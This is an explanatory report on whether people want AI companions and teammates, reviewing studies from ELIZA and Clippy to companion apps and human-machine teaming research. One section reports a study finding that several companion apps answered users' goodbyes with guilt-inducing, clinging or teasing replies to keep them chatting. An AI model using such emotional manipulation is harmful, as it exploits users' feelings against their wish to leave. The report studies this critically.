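# Do people want AI companions and AI teammates? Attitudes to conversational AI before and after ChatGPT

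## What the question is and what counts as evidence

Conversational AI is software that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language. The best-known early example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' statements as questions. Later examples include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and today's chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing). Agents are chatbots that can also take actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or running code.

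Companies now sell conversational AI as a friend for the lonely and as a colleague for the office. It is hard to find out whether people want it in either role, because "want" can mean several things and each method of measuring it is prone to its own kind of error.

### Tool, companion, teammate

A tool answers a question or does a job when its user asks. A companion exists for the relationship itself, as a friend, partner or confidant. In the strict sense, an AI companion is a product that a company builds for that role, such as Replika. An AI teammate is a system that an organisation presents as a member of a working group with its own role, and not only as one person's tool.

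The same product often serves as both a tool and a companion. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", so ChatGPT becomes a companion when someone turns to it for company. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) says that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architecture, and that a companion is distinguished by its purpose and the settings that serve it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted people's ChatGPT conversations by the role the chatbot played. When it served as an assistant, people mostly brought it tasks such as drafting emails and translating. When it served as a companion, role-play made up 43.3% of the conversations and mental health 24.3%. Companion conversations were less common than assistant ones, but their share was growing. In this report, "companion use" therefore means using any chatbot, including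 a general-purpose one, for company, emotional support or personal talk.

A teammate differs from a tool mostly in its place in the group. In *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (2026), Nuñez described Slack Code, which puts existing coding agents into the shared channels of the workplace messaging service Slack. Most work with such agents had been one-on-one and out of other people's sight, but Slack Code let a whole team watch and steer. Researchers were debating whether this kind of change turns a tool into a teammate well before ChatGPT.

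Someone can want a chatbot to listen to them without wanting an AI friend. Suppose a woman lies awake after a quarrel with her sister, and everyone she might call is asleep. She tells a chatbot what happened, reads its patient reply and feels calmer. She may still find the idea of an AI friend absurd, and she might delete the app if it messaged her at breakfast to ask how she was feeling. If a pollster asked, she would truthfully say both that a chatbot has helped her and that she would not like an AI companion.

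*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses what people write about talking to chatbots. One person described working odd hours and coming home to no one to talk to. People often found the replies attentive while knowing they were talking to something artificial. The material also includes advice to go out and meet real people instead.

Two more terms help describe people's relationships with AI. Social presence is the impression that a machine is someone there with you. Designers create it with a name, a voice, humour, praise or unprompted messages. Anthropomorphism is attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. Even a simple program can trigger it, as when some of ELIZA's users credited the program with understanding despite knowing how simple it was.

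Experimenters can vary social presence while keeping the rest of the system the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an openly available language model to vary how much it behaved as if it were seeking a relationship. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed experiences of their own. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. The warmest version put people off somewhat. On average, participants still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend, though warmth moved their ratings about 14 points towards "friend".

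Human-like descriptions of AI seem to affect people's attitudes less than human-like behaviour does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about AI systems, worded either in human terms ("how they think") or in mechanical ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views on who is responsible for AI's harms, whether it will replace workers, or the other topics in the survey. Participants read the pages in one sitting, and years of reading such language in headlines may have a different effect.

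### What people say and what they do

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they choose or keep using. Revealed preferences can seem more trustworthy because people can easily say they want something without acting on it.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and collected chat histories from 237 of them. Only 11.8% of those surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had held at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

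Differences in measurement could explain the gap between the survey answers and the chat histories, though some of it probably reflects people wanting company from machines and not admitting it. The survey question allowed only one main reason, so someone who came for entertainment and also enjoyed the company could not report both. The chat histories covered about twenty sessions per person, so "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a romantic scene can be part of a story rather than a sign of attachment. Estimates of how many users want a companion therefore depend on the measure, even on a single website.

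### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Opinion polls are the only good way to hear from people who stay away from the technology, and a poll with a random sample can describe a whole country, but the wording matters a great deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys on AI in general. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, offered a middle answer; 37% chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. The two polls were three months apart, so the gap is much more likely to come from the different questions than from a large change in opinion. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, which is some reason to trust polls more for which way opinion leans than for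 how far. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

Many respondents are also judging something they have never tried. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, in which one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and fewer used them for companionship. Pew Research Center figures from the same survey show that 51% did not use chatbots at all. Most adults who are asked about AI companions therefore have to imagine the experience. Their refusal still counts as a preference, even if they have never tried one, and six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. But people can be wrong when they predict how having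 an AI companion would feel.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to predict how lonely and disconnected they would feel after fifteen minutes with an AI companion, and then had them do it. Predictions averaged 43.6 on a 100-point scale, and reports afterwards averaged 34.5. A group who watched YouTube instead made nearly the same mistake, predicting 45.1 and reporting 36.8, so some of the error may be pessimism about time alone with a screen rather than prejudice against machines.

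Usage records cover people who have actually used the product, so they don't rely on anyone imagining what it would be like. But they don't show why people use it. People may open an app from habit or because nobody else is awake, or stay because the design makes it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent a thousand goodbyes to five popular companion apps and got a guilt-inducing, clinging or teasing reply to 37% of them. (A sixth app, designed for wellness, produced none.) They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, and 3.6 after a reply hinting that it had one more thing to say. Across the tactics, curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Among 250 conversations that continued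 past the goodbye, three-quarters contained a fresh statement that the person wanted to leave, which a company counting messages would have recorded as engagement.

Habit and enjoyment can also diverge gradually. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues tracked how much participants liked their AI and how much they wanted it, measured by how sad they felt when conversations ended. Both rose for 45.2% of participants, as we would hope if use is to count as evidence of preference. But 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the two groups could look much alike in a usage log.

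An experiment can show what causes what, because the researcher assigns treatments at random, but its weakness is usually the situation it puts people in. The loneliness study by De Freitas and colleagues is typical. Its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned three dollars each. Talking to the AI reduced their loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, with 54 people in one group and 46 in the other. That person was another paid participant they had never met, so the study did not compare the AI with a friend. The tests date from April 2023 and used a model that is now very old, although another experiment in the same paper ran for a week and also found a reduction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) discusses the result alongside a different experiment, in which daily texting with a randomly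 assigned human peer eased loneliness more than texting with an AI. Those human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may account for some of the difference.

Most experiments last only one session, so their results also reflect novelty. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Measuring only the first session would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

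Interviews can reveal reasons, mixed feelings and unexpected uses that other methods miss, but they cover few people, so the results depend heavily on who is interviewed. Before running their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues interviewed Replika's chief executive and her investors, who all suggested that customers come because they are lonely and that the app helps. The researchers also asked 42 people outside that group which technologies they turned to when lonely. Social media and YouTube were the most common answers, and no one mentioned an AI companion. Everyone may have answered honestly, but the two groups were selected differently. Selection also matters among ordinary users. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users generally viewed AI more positively than ChatGPT users, who were more cautious. A researcher who recruits only a companion app's fans will hear the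 more positive account and miss people who have deleted the app.

### Why a trend is not a change of mind

Most evidence on how attitudes change over time comes from repeated cross-sections, which are surveys that ask a new sample the same questions each time. These surveys can show that attitudes in a population have changed, but not that using AI changed anyone's mind, as the following invented example illustrates.

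In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 20 use chatbots in the first year, and 8 of them (40%) worry about AI. Among the 80 non-users, 48 (60%) worry. Over the next year, 30 non-users take up chatbots because their employers insist, and 18 of them (also 60%) are worriers. The town now has 50 users, of whom 26 (52%) worry. The share of users who worry has risen from 40% to 52% even though nobody has changed their mind, and a pollster comparing the two years may well conclude, wrongly, that using chatbots makes people anxious. It is also possible for equal numbers of people to change their minds in opposite directions, leaving the total unchanged.

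News can also change the opinions of people who never use the product. Hou and colleagues gave another group a set of articles on the dangers of AI, and reading them once shifted the group's views substantially. The wording of a question may also change partway through a trend. In 2026, Pew Research Center dropped a short preamble from its question on how much people have heard about AI. The share answering "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and was 48% in 2026 without the preamble, so the edit probably had little effect on the trend.

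To show that using AI changes people's attitudes, researchers need to survey the same people before and after, and have a comparison group, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the cold ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the AI's warmth made no detectable difference a month later. So using these machines can change what people say they want from them, at least when people are assigned a warm one.

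Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa with its Echo speaker in 2014. Replika opened to the public in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026. *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate* (Wheatley, 2026) described it as living inside Slack. Slack Code followed in August and ChatGPT Space in September. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) also reported ChatGPT's arrival in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

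## What people expected of talking machines before ChatGPT

### ELIZA

People talked to ELIZA by typing sentences on a typewriter linked to a large shared computer at MIT, and the replies were printed on the same typewriter. The program had no information about its users and almost none about the world. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, compared it to a foreigner with a good ear and very little English, who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. The question sounds sympathetic, but he could have formed it from any words that followed "I am".

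ELIZA did this with keywords and templates. It scanned each sentence for keywords and worked from the highest-ranked one it found. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" because people who say "everybody" often have someone particular in mind, so the program responded with a question about who that was. Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for rebuilding it. One template matched "you" with "me" somewhere after it, and split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rebuilding rule then put the third piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When a template had several rebuilding rules, the program rotated through them to avoid repetition.

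When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA typed a stock reply such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. Near the start of the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had no rule for "bullies", so it used a reply it had stored when she typed the word "my", but the question reads like a therapist's insight.

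Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear ignorant without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient and helps them feel understood, whether or not it is true. ELIZA's users likewise assumed that the program had reasons for what it said.

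Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The most famous story is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew what it was. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces the story to an account he published in 1967. Later writers often confused her with the woman in the published ELIZA conversation. Drafts in the MIT archive show that Weizenbaum tidied that conversation before publishing it, and he may have assembled it from several.

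The evidence on how people responded to ELIZA is thin, consisting of one man's recollections and an edited transcript. The request for privacy is also ambiguous, because someone typing about her troubles while her boss watches has a good reason to want him to leave, whatever she thinks of the program.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was alarmed that knowing how the program worked did not seem to protect anyone. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he feared that people would credit computers with thoughts and feelings, grow attached to them, and come to put the machines' decisions above human intuition and needs.

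Weizenbaum was also shocked that therapists wanted to use such programs on patients, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a teaching page on his book. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum for a while, was one of them. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), his group's first report, came out a month after Weizenbaum's paper. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Colby reasoned that patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a program they could use at any time would be better, whatever its drawbacks. His argument depends only on patients having almost no alternative, whether or not they like talking to a machine, and people have defended AI company on the same grounds ever since.

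Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines and never meant to build a chatbot. There is decent evidence for this. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposes experiments on what people believe about a machine after talking to it. An outline in his archive plans more experiments, on how people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they typed. Weizenbaum never ran these experiments, but researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation, and found that people kept disputing whether the computer was intelligent. According to Shrager, work on the question then petered out.

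### Politeness towards computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, tested whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people.

Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder assessment of someone's performance to that person than to a third party. Nass and his colleagues had people take a lesson from a computer and then rate its performance, either on the same computer, on a different one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive ratings, even though they were experienced computer users and denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people thought better of a computer that praised them, even when they had been told that the praise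 had nothing to do with their work.

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people. They attributed this to automatic social habits, which a few cues, such as words on a screen and taking turns, are enough to trigger. They did not think their subjects believed the machine was a person.

The experiments measured how people behaved towards a machine that was already in front of them. They didn't measure whether people wanted a sociable machine, so they don't quite support the conclusion many designers drew, that software should have manners and a personality.

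The claim that people treat computers and humans alike also turned out to be too strong. *Like Having a Really bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) contrasts it with a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, which varied whether people thought they were talking to a human or a computer. Those who believed their partner was human put more effort into the conversation, said more about the relationship between them, and pushed back harder when the partner was assertive. People may well extend basic courtesies to a machine and still hold back most of what they would put into a friendship. Even the courtesies may depend on novelty. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and did not find the effect. She suggested this was because people had become used to desktop computers since the 1990s.

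### Clippy

In 1997, Microsoft, which Reeves and Nass had advised, introduced a huge number of office workers to a social character called the Office Assistant. By default it was an animated paperclip, known as Clippy, that sat on top of the document and offered help without being asked. Its most notorious line was that the user seemed to be writing a letter. People disliked it so much that Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and made fun of it in advertisements for the new version of Office. The company removed it from Office in 2007.

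Clippy was bad at its job, so its unpopularity doesn't necessarily mean that office workers don't want a companion in their word processor. Microsoft researchers had built a prototype, Lumière, that estimated from a person's actions and experience how likely they were to need help. The product that shipped used much simpler rules to decide when to interrupt and kept no lasting profile of each user, so it could offer the same beginner's tip to someone who had written hundreds of letters.

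Nass thought Clippy's manners were the problem. In *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010), he and Corina Yen describe a revised version that asked whether its advice had been useful. If the user said no, Clippy became indignant on the user's behalf and offered to help write a complaint to Microsoft. Nass showed it to 25 people and reported that all of them loved it. The new Clippy was no better at giving advice and was more of a character than before, so the test suggests that people could enjoy a social character on their screen. It doesn't tell us much about whether they would still enjoy it after repeated use, when the joke about Microsoft was no longer new.

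Clippy was the first large case of people objecting to what researchers now call proactivity, which means acting or speaking without being asked. People objected partly because Clippy interrupted at bad times, which better software could improve, and partly because it was the one starting the conversation. Some people would rather not be interrupted even by good advice.

### What voice assistants taught people to expect

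Voice assistants, by contrast, usually responded only when people spoke to them, and people mostly stopped doing so. In a survey from the mid-2010s, 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri, but only 30% used it regularly.

Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen of Microsoft Research interviewed 14 people, nine men and five women, who had all used an assistant regularly for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two of them used more than one. Anyone who had given up on assistants was ineligible, so the study covered people for whom the technology had worked comparatively well. Even so, the assistants had fallen short of all 14 participants' initial expectations.

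Most participants used their assistant when their hands were busy, such as while cycling, driving or looking after children. They asked about the weather or set reminders. At first they spoke in ordinary sentences, but they learned to drop words, slow down and over-enunciate. Four of the five women said that the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice. People usually stopped asking the assistant to do an important task after it had failed at it two to six times. One woman, whom the study calls Sarah, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt for a while before deciding "no, you're always going to be rubbish". The paper's title also comes from her. Hardly anyone would let an assistant place a phone call, because it might ring someone they hadn't spoken to for years.

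Nearly all the participants had started by playing with the assistant, asking it silly questions to get the funny replies its programmers had written. The jokes drew people in but also misled them. A witty reply made the assistant seem to have understood the question, so people without a technical background expected it to understand the next one too, and were annoyed when it ran a web search instead. Google Now had much less personality, and its users thought of it as a way to search by voice and had a more accurate idea of what it could do. There were only five of them, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that social presence can make people less satisfied with a system by raising their expectations.

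Several participants said they would have liked more natural conversation, though what they described was fairly modest. Allan, for example, wanted to ask about today's weather and then say "what about tomorrow?" without starting again. He wanted a better tool, and current chatbots can easily handle this kind of follow-up question.

Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, asked more directly whether people wanted social talk from a machine. They interviewed 17 students and staff from a university, with an average age of 31. Participants first described what makes a good conversation with another person, and then went back over the same qualities with a machine in mind. They kept most of the words and changed what the words meant:

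| Quality | With another person | With a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Being able to share something personal | Knowing who can see the data |
| Common ground | Shared interests and memories, built up together | The machine remembers your preferences |
| Listening | Showing interest and wanting to hear more | Recognising the words the first time |
| Humour | Part of what makes talk enjoyable | A novelty |

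They saw little point in going further. One said, "I don't know why I would want my tool to be vulnerable", and another would have been "quite upset" to discover common ground with a computer. When they saw value in a machine that keeps someone company, it was for other people, such as isolated older people or those struggling with their mental health. Colby had made a similar argument in the 1960s.

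These answers call for some caution. About three-quarters of the group had used a voice assistant, but most of them only very infrequently, and Clark and colleagues did not have them talk to a machine during the study. The order of the interview may also have mattered, since someone who has just described their closest friends is likely to judge Siri a poor candidate for friendship. The researchers suspected that people had little appetite for social talk partly because they had only used machines that were bad at it.

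### The perfect assistant

In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) avoided that difficulty by telling people to forget about technical limits. In an online survey, 205 native speakers of British English wrote both sides of conversations with a perfect assistant in their home. The survey set eight situations, including choosing a film, packing for Italy and being unable to sleep, and participants made up a ninth. Altogether they wrote 1,835 dialogues.

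The assistant in these dialogues is much livelier than Siri was. Most participants (83.4%) had it think ahead at least once, for example by offering to book cinema tickets after reading out the film times, and 58.5% gave it knowledge of the user's habits or tastes. Small talk by the assistant was included by 40.0% and jokes by 45.4%, though most of the jokes came in the situation that called for one. Only 8.3% ever had it disagree with the user, and three people had it refuse a request.

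People did want assistants to take initiative, at least in these dialogues, but mostly in conversations they had started themselves. The user spoke first in 91.9% of the dialogues. The main exception was when loud music was disturbing the neighbours, where the assistant spoke first 27.3% of the time. Clippy's initiative was different, because it offered to help with a letter when nobody had said anything to it.

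Völkel and colleagues also classified the assistant's role in the situations people made up. In 71.6% of cases it was an assistant with some judgement of its own, and in 26.9% it was a plain tool. Only three of the 205 people made it a friend. This is probably the best evidence from before ChatGPT on whether low ability put people off machine friendship, because the instructions removed ability as a constraint and still almost nobody asked for a friend.

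Yet about a fifth of participants (20.5%) wrote at least one exchange that was personal, like a conversation between friends. In the sleepless-night situation, some had the user tell the assistant about a fear of public speaking, trouble at work or the strain of raising an autistic child, and the assistant offered comfort or advice. These participants showed a user turning to the assistant for companionship, though they did not necessarily imagine the assistant as a companion.

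The method probably undercounts the wish for friendship somewhat. Most of the assigned situations were household tasks, and someone who has just written about alarms and light switches may well invent another task when given a free choice. The method may also exaggerate the wish for jokes and opinions, since people who spend half an hour writing a script have some reason to make it entertaining. Völkel and colleagues warn that people's idea of a perfect assistant might change after they had lived with one.

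### Robot carers and the first companion apps

Pollsters in these years mostly asked about robots, and the answers depended heavily on what the robot was for. *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), a survey of about 27,000 people for the European Commission's Eurobarometer series, found that 70% had a positive view of robots in general. People liked robots for space exploration, manufacturing and dangerous work, but 60% said robots should be banned from the care of children, older people and disabled people, more than for any other area. The share with a positive view of robots fell to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017. In 2017, only about a quarter of Europeans said they would be comfortable with a robot providing services and companionship when they were old or infirm.

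Americans were somewhat more open to the idea. In *Automation in Everyday Life*, Smith and Anderson (2017) reported a Pew Research Center survey that asked 4,135 adults about a robot caregiver for older people that would be on call day and night, help with household chores and be able to hold a conversation. Of those surveyed, 41% said they would be interested in one for themselves or a family member, and 59% said they would not. The most common reason for refusing was the lack of human touch. 70% thought such robots would relieve younger people of worry about ageing relatives, and 64% thought they would leave older people more isolated, so many people evidently believed both.

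The polls are only a rough guide to what people thought about conversational AI, because almost none of the respondents had encountered the kind of robot they were asked about. A robot that lifts someone out of bed also raises worries that a chatbot doesn't. The 2017 European question combined services and companionship in one item, so we can't tell which of them people were rejecting.

Meanwhile, many people had started talking to social chatbots. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, with the personality of a teenage girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reported that it had communicated with more than 660 million users, a total that includes anyone who tried it once out of curiosity. Its sessions averaged 23 exchanges, while voice assistants rarely got past one or two. But the team designed XiaoIce to keep conversations going and measured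 success by the number of exchanges in a session, and a long conversation isn't necessarily one the user wanted.

For *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had formed a friendship with Replika. Most downloaded it out of curiosity and began with small talk. They told it more as they came to find it accepting and nonjudgmental, though some disclosed very personal things quite early. Many said the relationship was good for their wellbeing. Some kept quiet about it because they expected other people to think it strange.

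The researchers recruited only people who had made friends with Replika, so we can't tell from the study how common this was, but the technology of the time was already good enough for some people. Replika's conversation was clumsy by today's standards, and its users could see its mistakes. Yet these 18 users had formed an emotional connection with software not much more capable than what one of Clark and colleagues' interviewees had in mind when saying that such a connection was impossible "because it's a machine".

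### Which objections better models could answer

By 2022, people had two kinds of complaint about talking machines. Some were about ability, such as when the machine misheard, forgot the last question, interrupted at the wrong moment or told stale jokes. Others were about the role the machine was given, and would apply even if it did everything well. Only the complaints about ability should fade as the models improve.

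Most of what Luger and Sellen heard was clearly about what assistants could or couldn't do. Their participants did not object to the idea of an assistant, and the man most forgiving of Siri's mistakes was a telecare adviser who had bought his iPhone hoping Siri would help his clients. Large language models solved Allan's problem with tomorrow's weather. They also removed a limitation that someone in the study by Clark and colleagues took as obvious, that you couldn't talk to a chatbot about "how you feel and why your morning sucked". Within four years, chatbots could hold that conversation and ask sensible questions.

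Other complaints are harder to interpret. "A machine can't really listen" may be a judgement about Siri or a belief about machines in general, and the person saying it may not know which. The human touch that Americans missed in a robot carer might mean warmth, which a machine can imitate fairly well, or the fact that a person has chosen to be there. An interview in 2019 couldn't separate these meanings because no machine was good enough to test which one people meant.

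Some objections to talking machines get stronger as the machines improve. The assistant that Völkel and colleagues' participants imagined knew what they liked to listen to while cooking and whether they had fallen asleep with the light on. In a third of the dialogues, either the assistant spoke first or the user spoke to it without calling its name, which implies that it was always listening. Yet people in other studies were uncomfortable with being listened to all the time, and for the participants in Clark and colleagues' interviews, trust in a machine depended largely on what happened to their data. A more intelligent assistant would still need this personal information to help in the way people asked for. Weizenbaum was alarmed that a few pages of rules could create an illusion of understanding, and a more fluent program would only make that illusion more convincing.

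Another of the 17 people Clark and colleagues interviewed made the clearest objection to the role, saying that a friend has the right to say no to you and that people would throw away a machine that did. Of the 205 people who were free to invent any assistant they liked, only three wrote one that ever refused.

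## The idea of the machine teammate before 2022

Colleagues, like friends, can refuse, disagree, or point out something nobody asked about. Engineers and psychologists were asking whether a machine could play a similar role in a working group long before companies sold AI friends. Much of the debate was about whether "teammate" was the right word, but they also debated what engineers should build and who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes.

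### Licklider's colleague and Engelbart's clerk

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) drew on a study of his own work. In 1957 the American psychologist had recorded what he did in the hours he counted as work, and found that about 85% of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours making their results comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He admitted that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take.

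A computer could do that labour, but not the way people used computers in 1960. Users had to work out the whole problem in advance, take it to a programmer, and wait days for a long sheet of numbers. Licklider pointed out that if anyone tried to direct a battle like this, it would be over before they had planned their second move. He wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and the computer to reveal flaws in their reasoning as they worked.

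Licklider called this symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other. It differed from machinery that merely extends someone's arm or eye, and from automated systems in which people do whatever the engineers couldn't automate. In his plan, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would calculate, draw graphs and test models. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, therefore overstates the computer's role by describing the partnership as "co-equal". Licklider also thought the partnership might be temporary, because machines could eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He guessed that it would last 15 years, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

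Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, focused instead on extending what a person can do. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an imagined architect designing a building on a computer screen three feet across. The architect points to two spots on a hillside and the computer shows the distance between them. Later he checks whether window glare could blind a driver on the road, and learns that one window will be a problem between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart saw the computer as one of several aids, along with language, working methods and training. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he called these aids the amplifier of a person's intelligence.

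Tong traces the dispute between "teammate" and "tool" to Licklider and Engelbart, but they differed less than this contrast suggests. Engelbart credited Licklider with the clearest general case for working with computers, and he called the architect's computer a "clerk", which is a job for a person. They differed mostly over who does the reasoning. Licklider wanted the machine to contribute to it, whereas Engelbart's architect does it himself, with much better equipment.

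### What joint work requires

By the early 2000s, people already shared work with machines in aircraft cockpits, and they often had problems doing so. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) noted that highly automated flight decks sometimes left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. If ice forms on a wing, for example, the automation can correct for the uneven lift without telling the crew. The crew may find out only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over with no time to prepare.

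Klein and colleagues compared this with how people work together, which they thought required four things. The first is a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. People must also be able to predict what the others will do, and to redirect one another when priorities change. Finally, they must maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. This takes continual effort even between humans. During an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander phone one of his staff because the shared display had changed and he couldn't tell whether that person had noticed.

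Their ten challenges apply these requirements to machines, and several have little to do with being good at the task. A machine in a team has to signal that it is having trouble before it fails, and recognise when a person is having trouble. It also has to draw attention to what matters without sending people too many alerts. The usual solution is an alarm with a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. Greater intelligence can make a machine harder to work with, because a system that keeps adapting to its user is harder to predict. Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or expected machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact, though some might one day join a team in the way a young child or a novice can.

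Shorter lists of requirements appeared before and after this one. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two: people must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. In an article on "coactive design", Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set out to make robots less like remote-controlled tools and more like "interdependent teammates". In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) gave three requirements. Observability means that others can see the relevant facts about a team member's state and knowledge. Predictability means that they can rely on what it will do next when they plan their own actions. Directability means that they can influence what it does, by a command or something subtler, such as a warning.

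Suppose a woman is coordinating a search for a missing walker, with six volunteers and a drone that carries a heat-sensing camera. She has divided the valley into twelve squares. Her map shows that the drone has covered square 5 but that mist hid a third of it, so she doesn't cross it off (observability). She knows the drone will fly to square 7 next and return for a new battery in twenty minutes, so she sends the volunteers to square 8 (predictability). When a volunteer finds a glove by the stream, she sends the drone there instead (directability).

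The requirements also apply in the other direction. The drone needs the volunteers' positions so that it doesn't keep reporting their body heat as a possible find, and their planned route so that it doesn't search the same ground. If two squares need a second look, it should be able to prompt her to change the plan. Johnson and Vera compare this kind of work to a duet, in which the players may have the same music as a soloist but must also keep adjusting to each other.

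The drone could do all this without a name, a voice or a sense of humour, so being good at teamwork is different from having social presence. Clippy had plenty of social presence but took little account of what its user already knew or was trying to do.

A machine can also meet the three requirements, at least in a basic way, without seeming much like a teammate. Johnson and Vera's example is the Roomba robot vacuum. The original bumped around the room at random, while a later model gave its owner a map of what it had cleaned and an estimate of how long the job would take, and let the owner schedule cleaning. They describe this as better teaming, but an owner could just as well call the later model a better tool.

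### The argument over the word "teammate"

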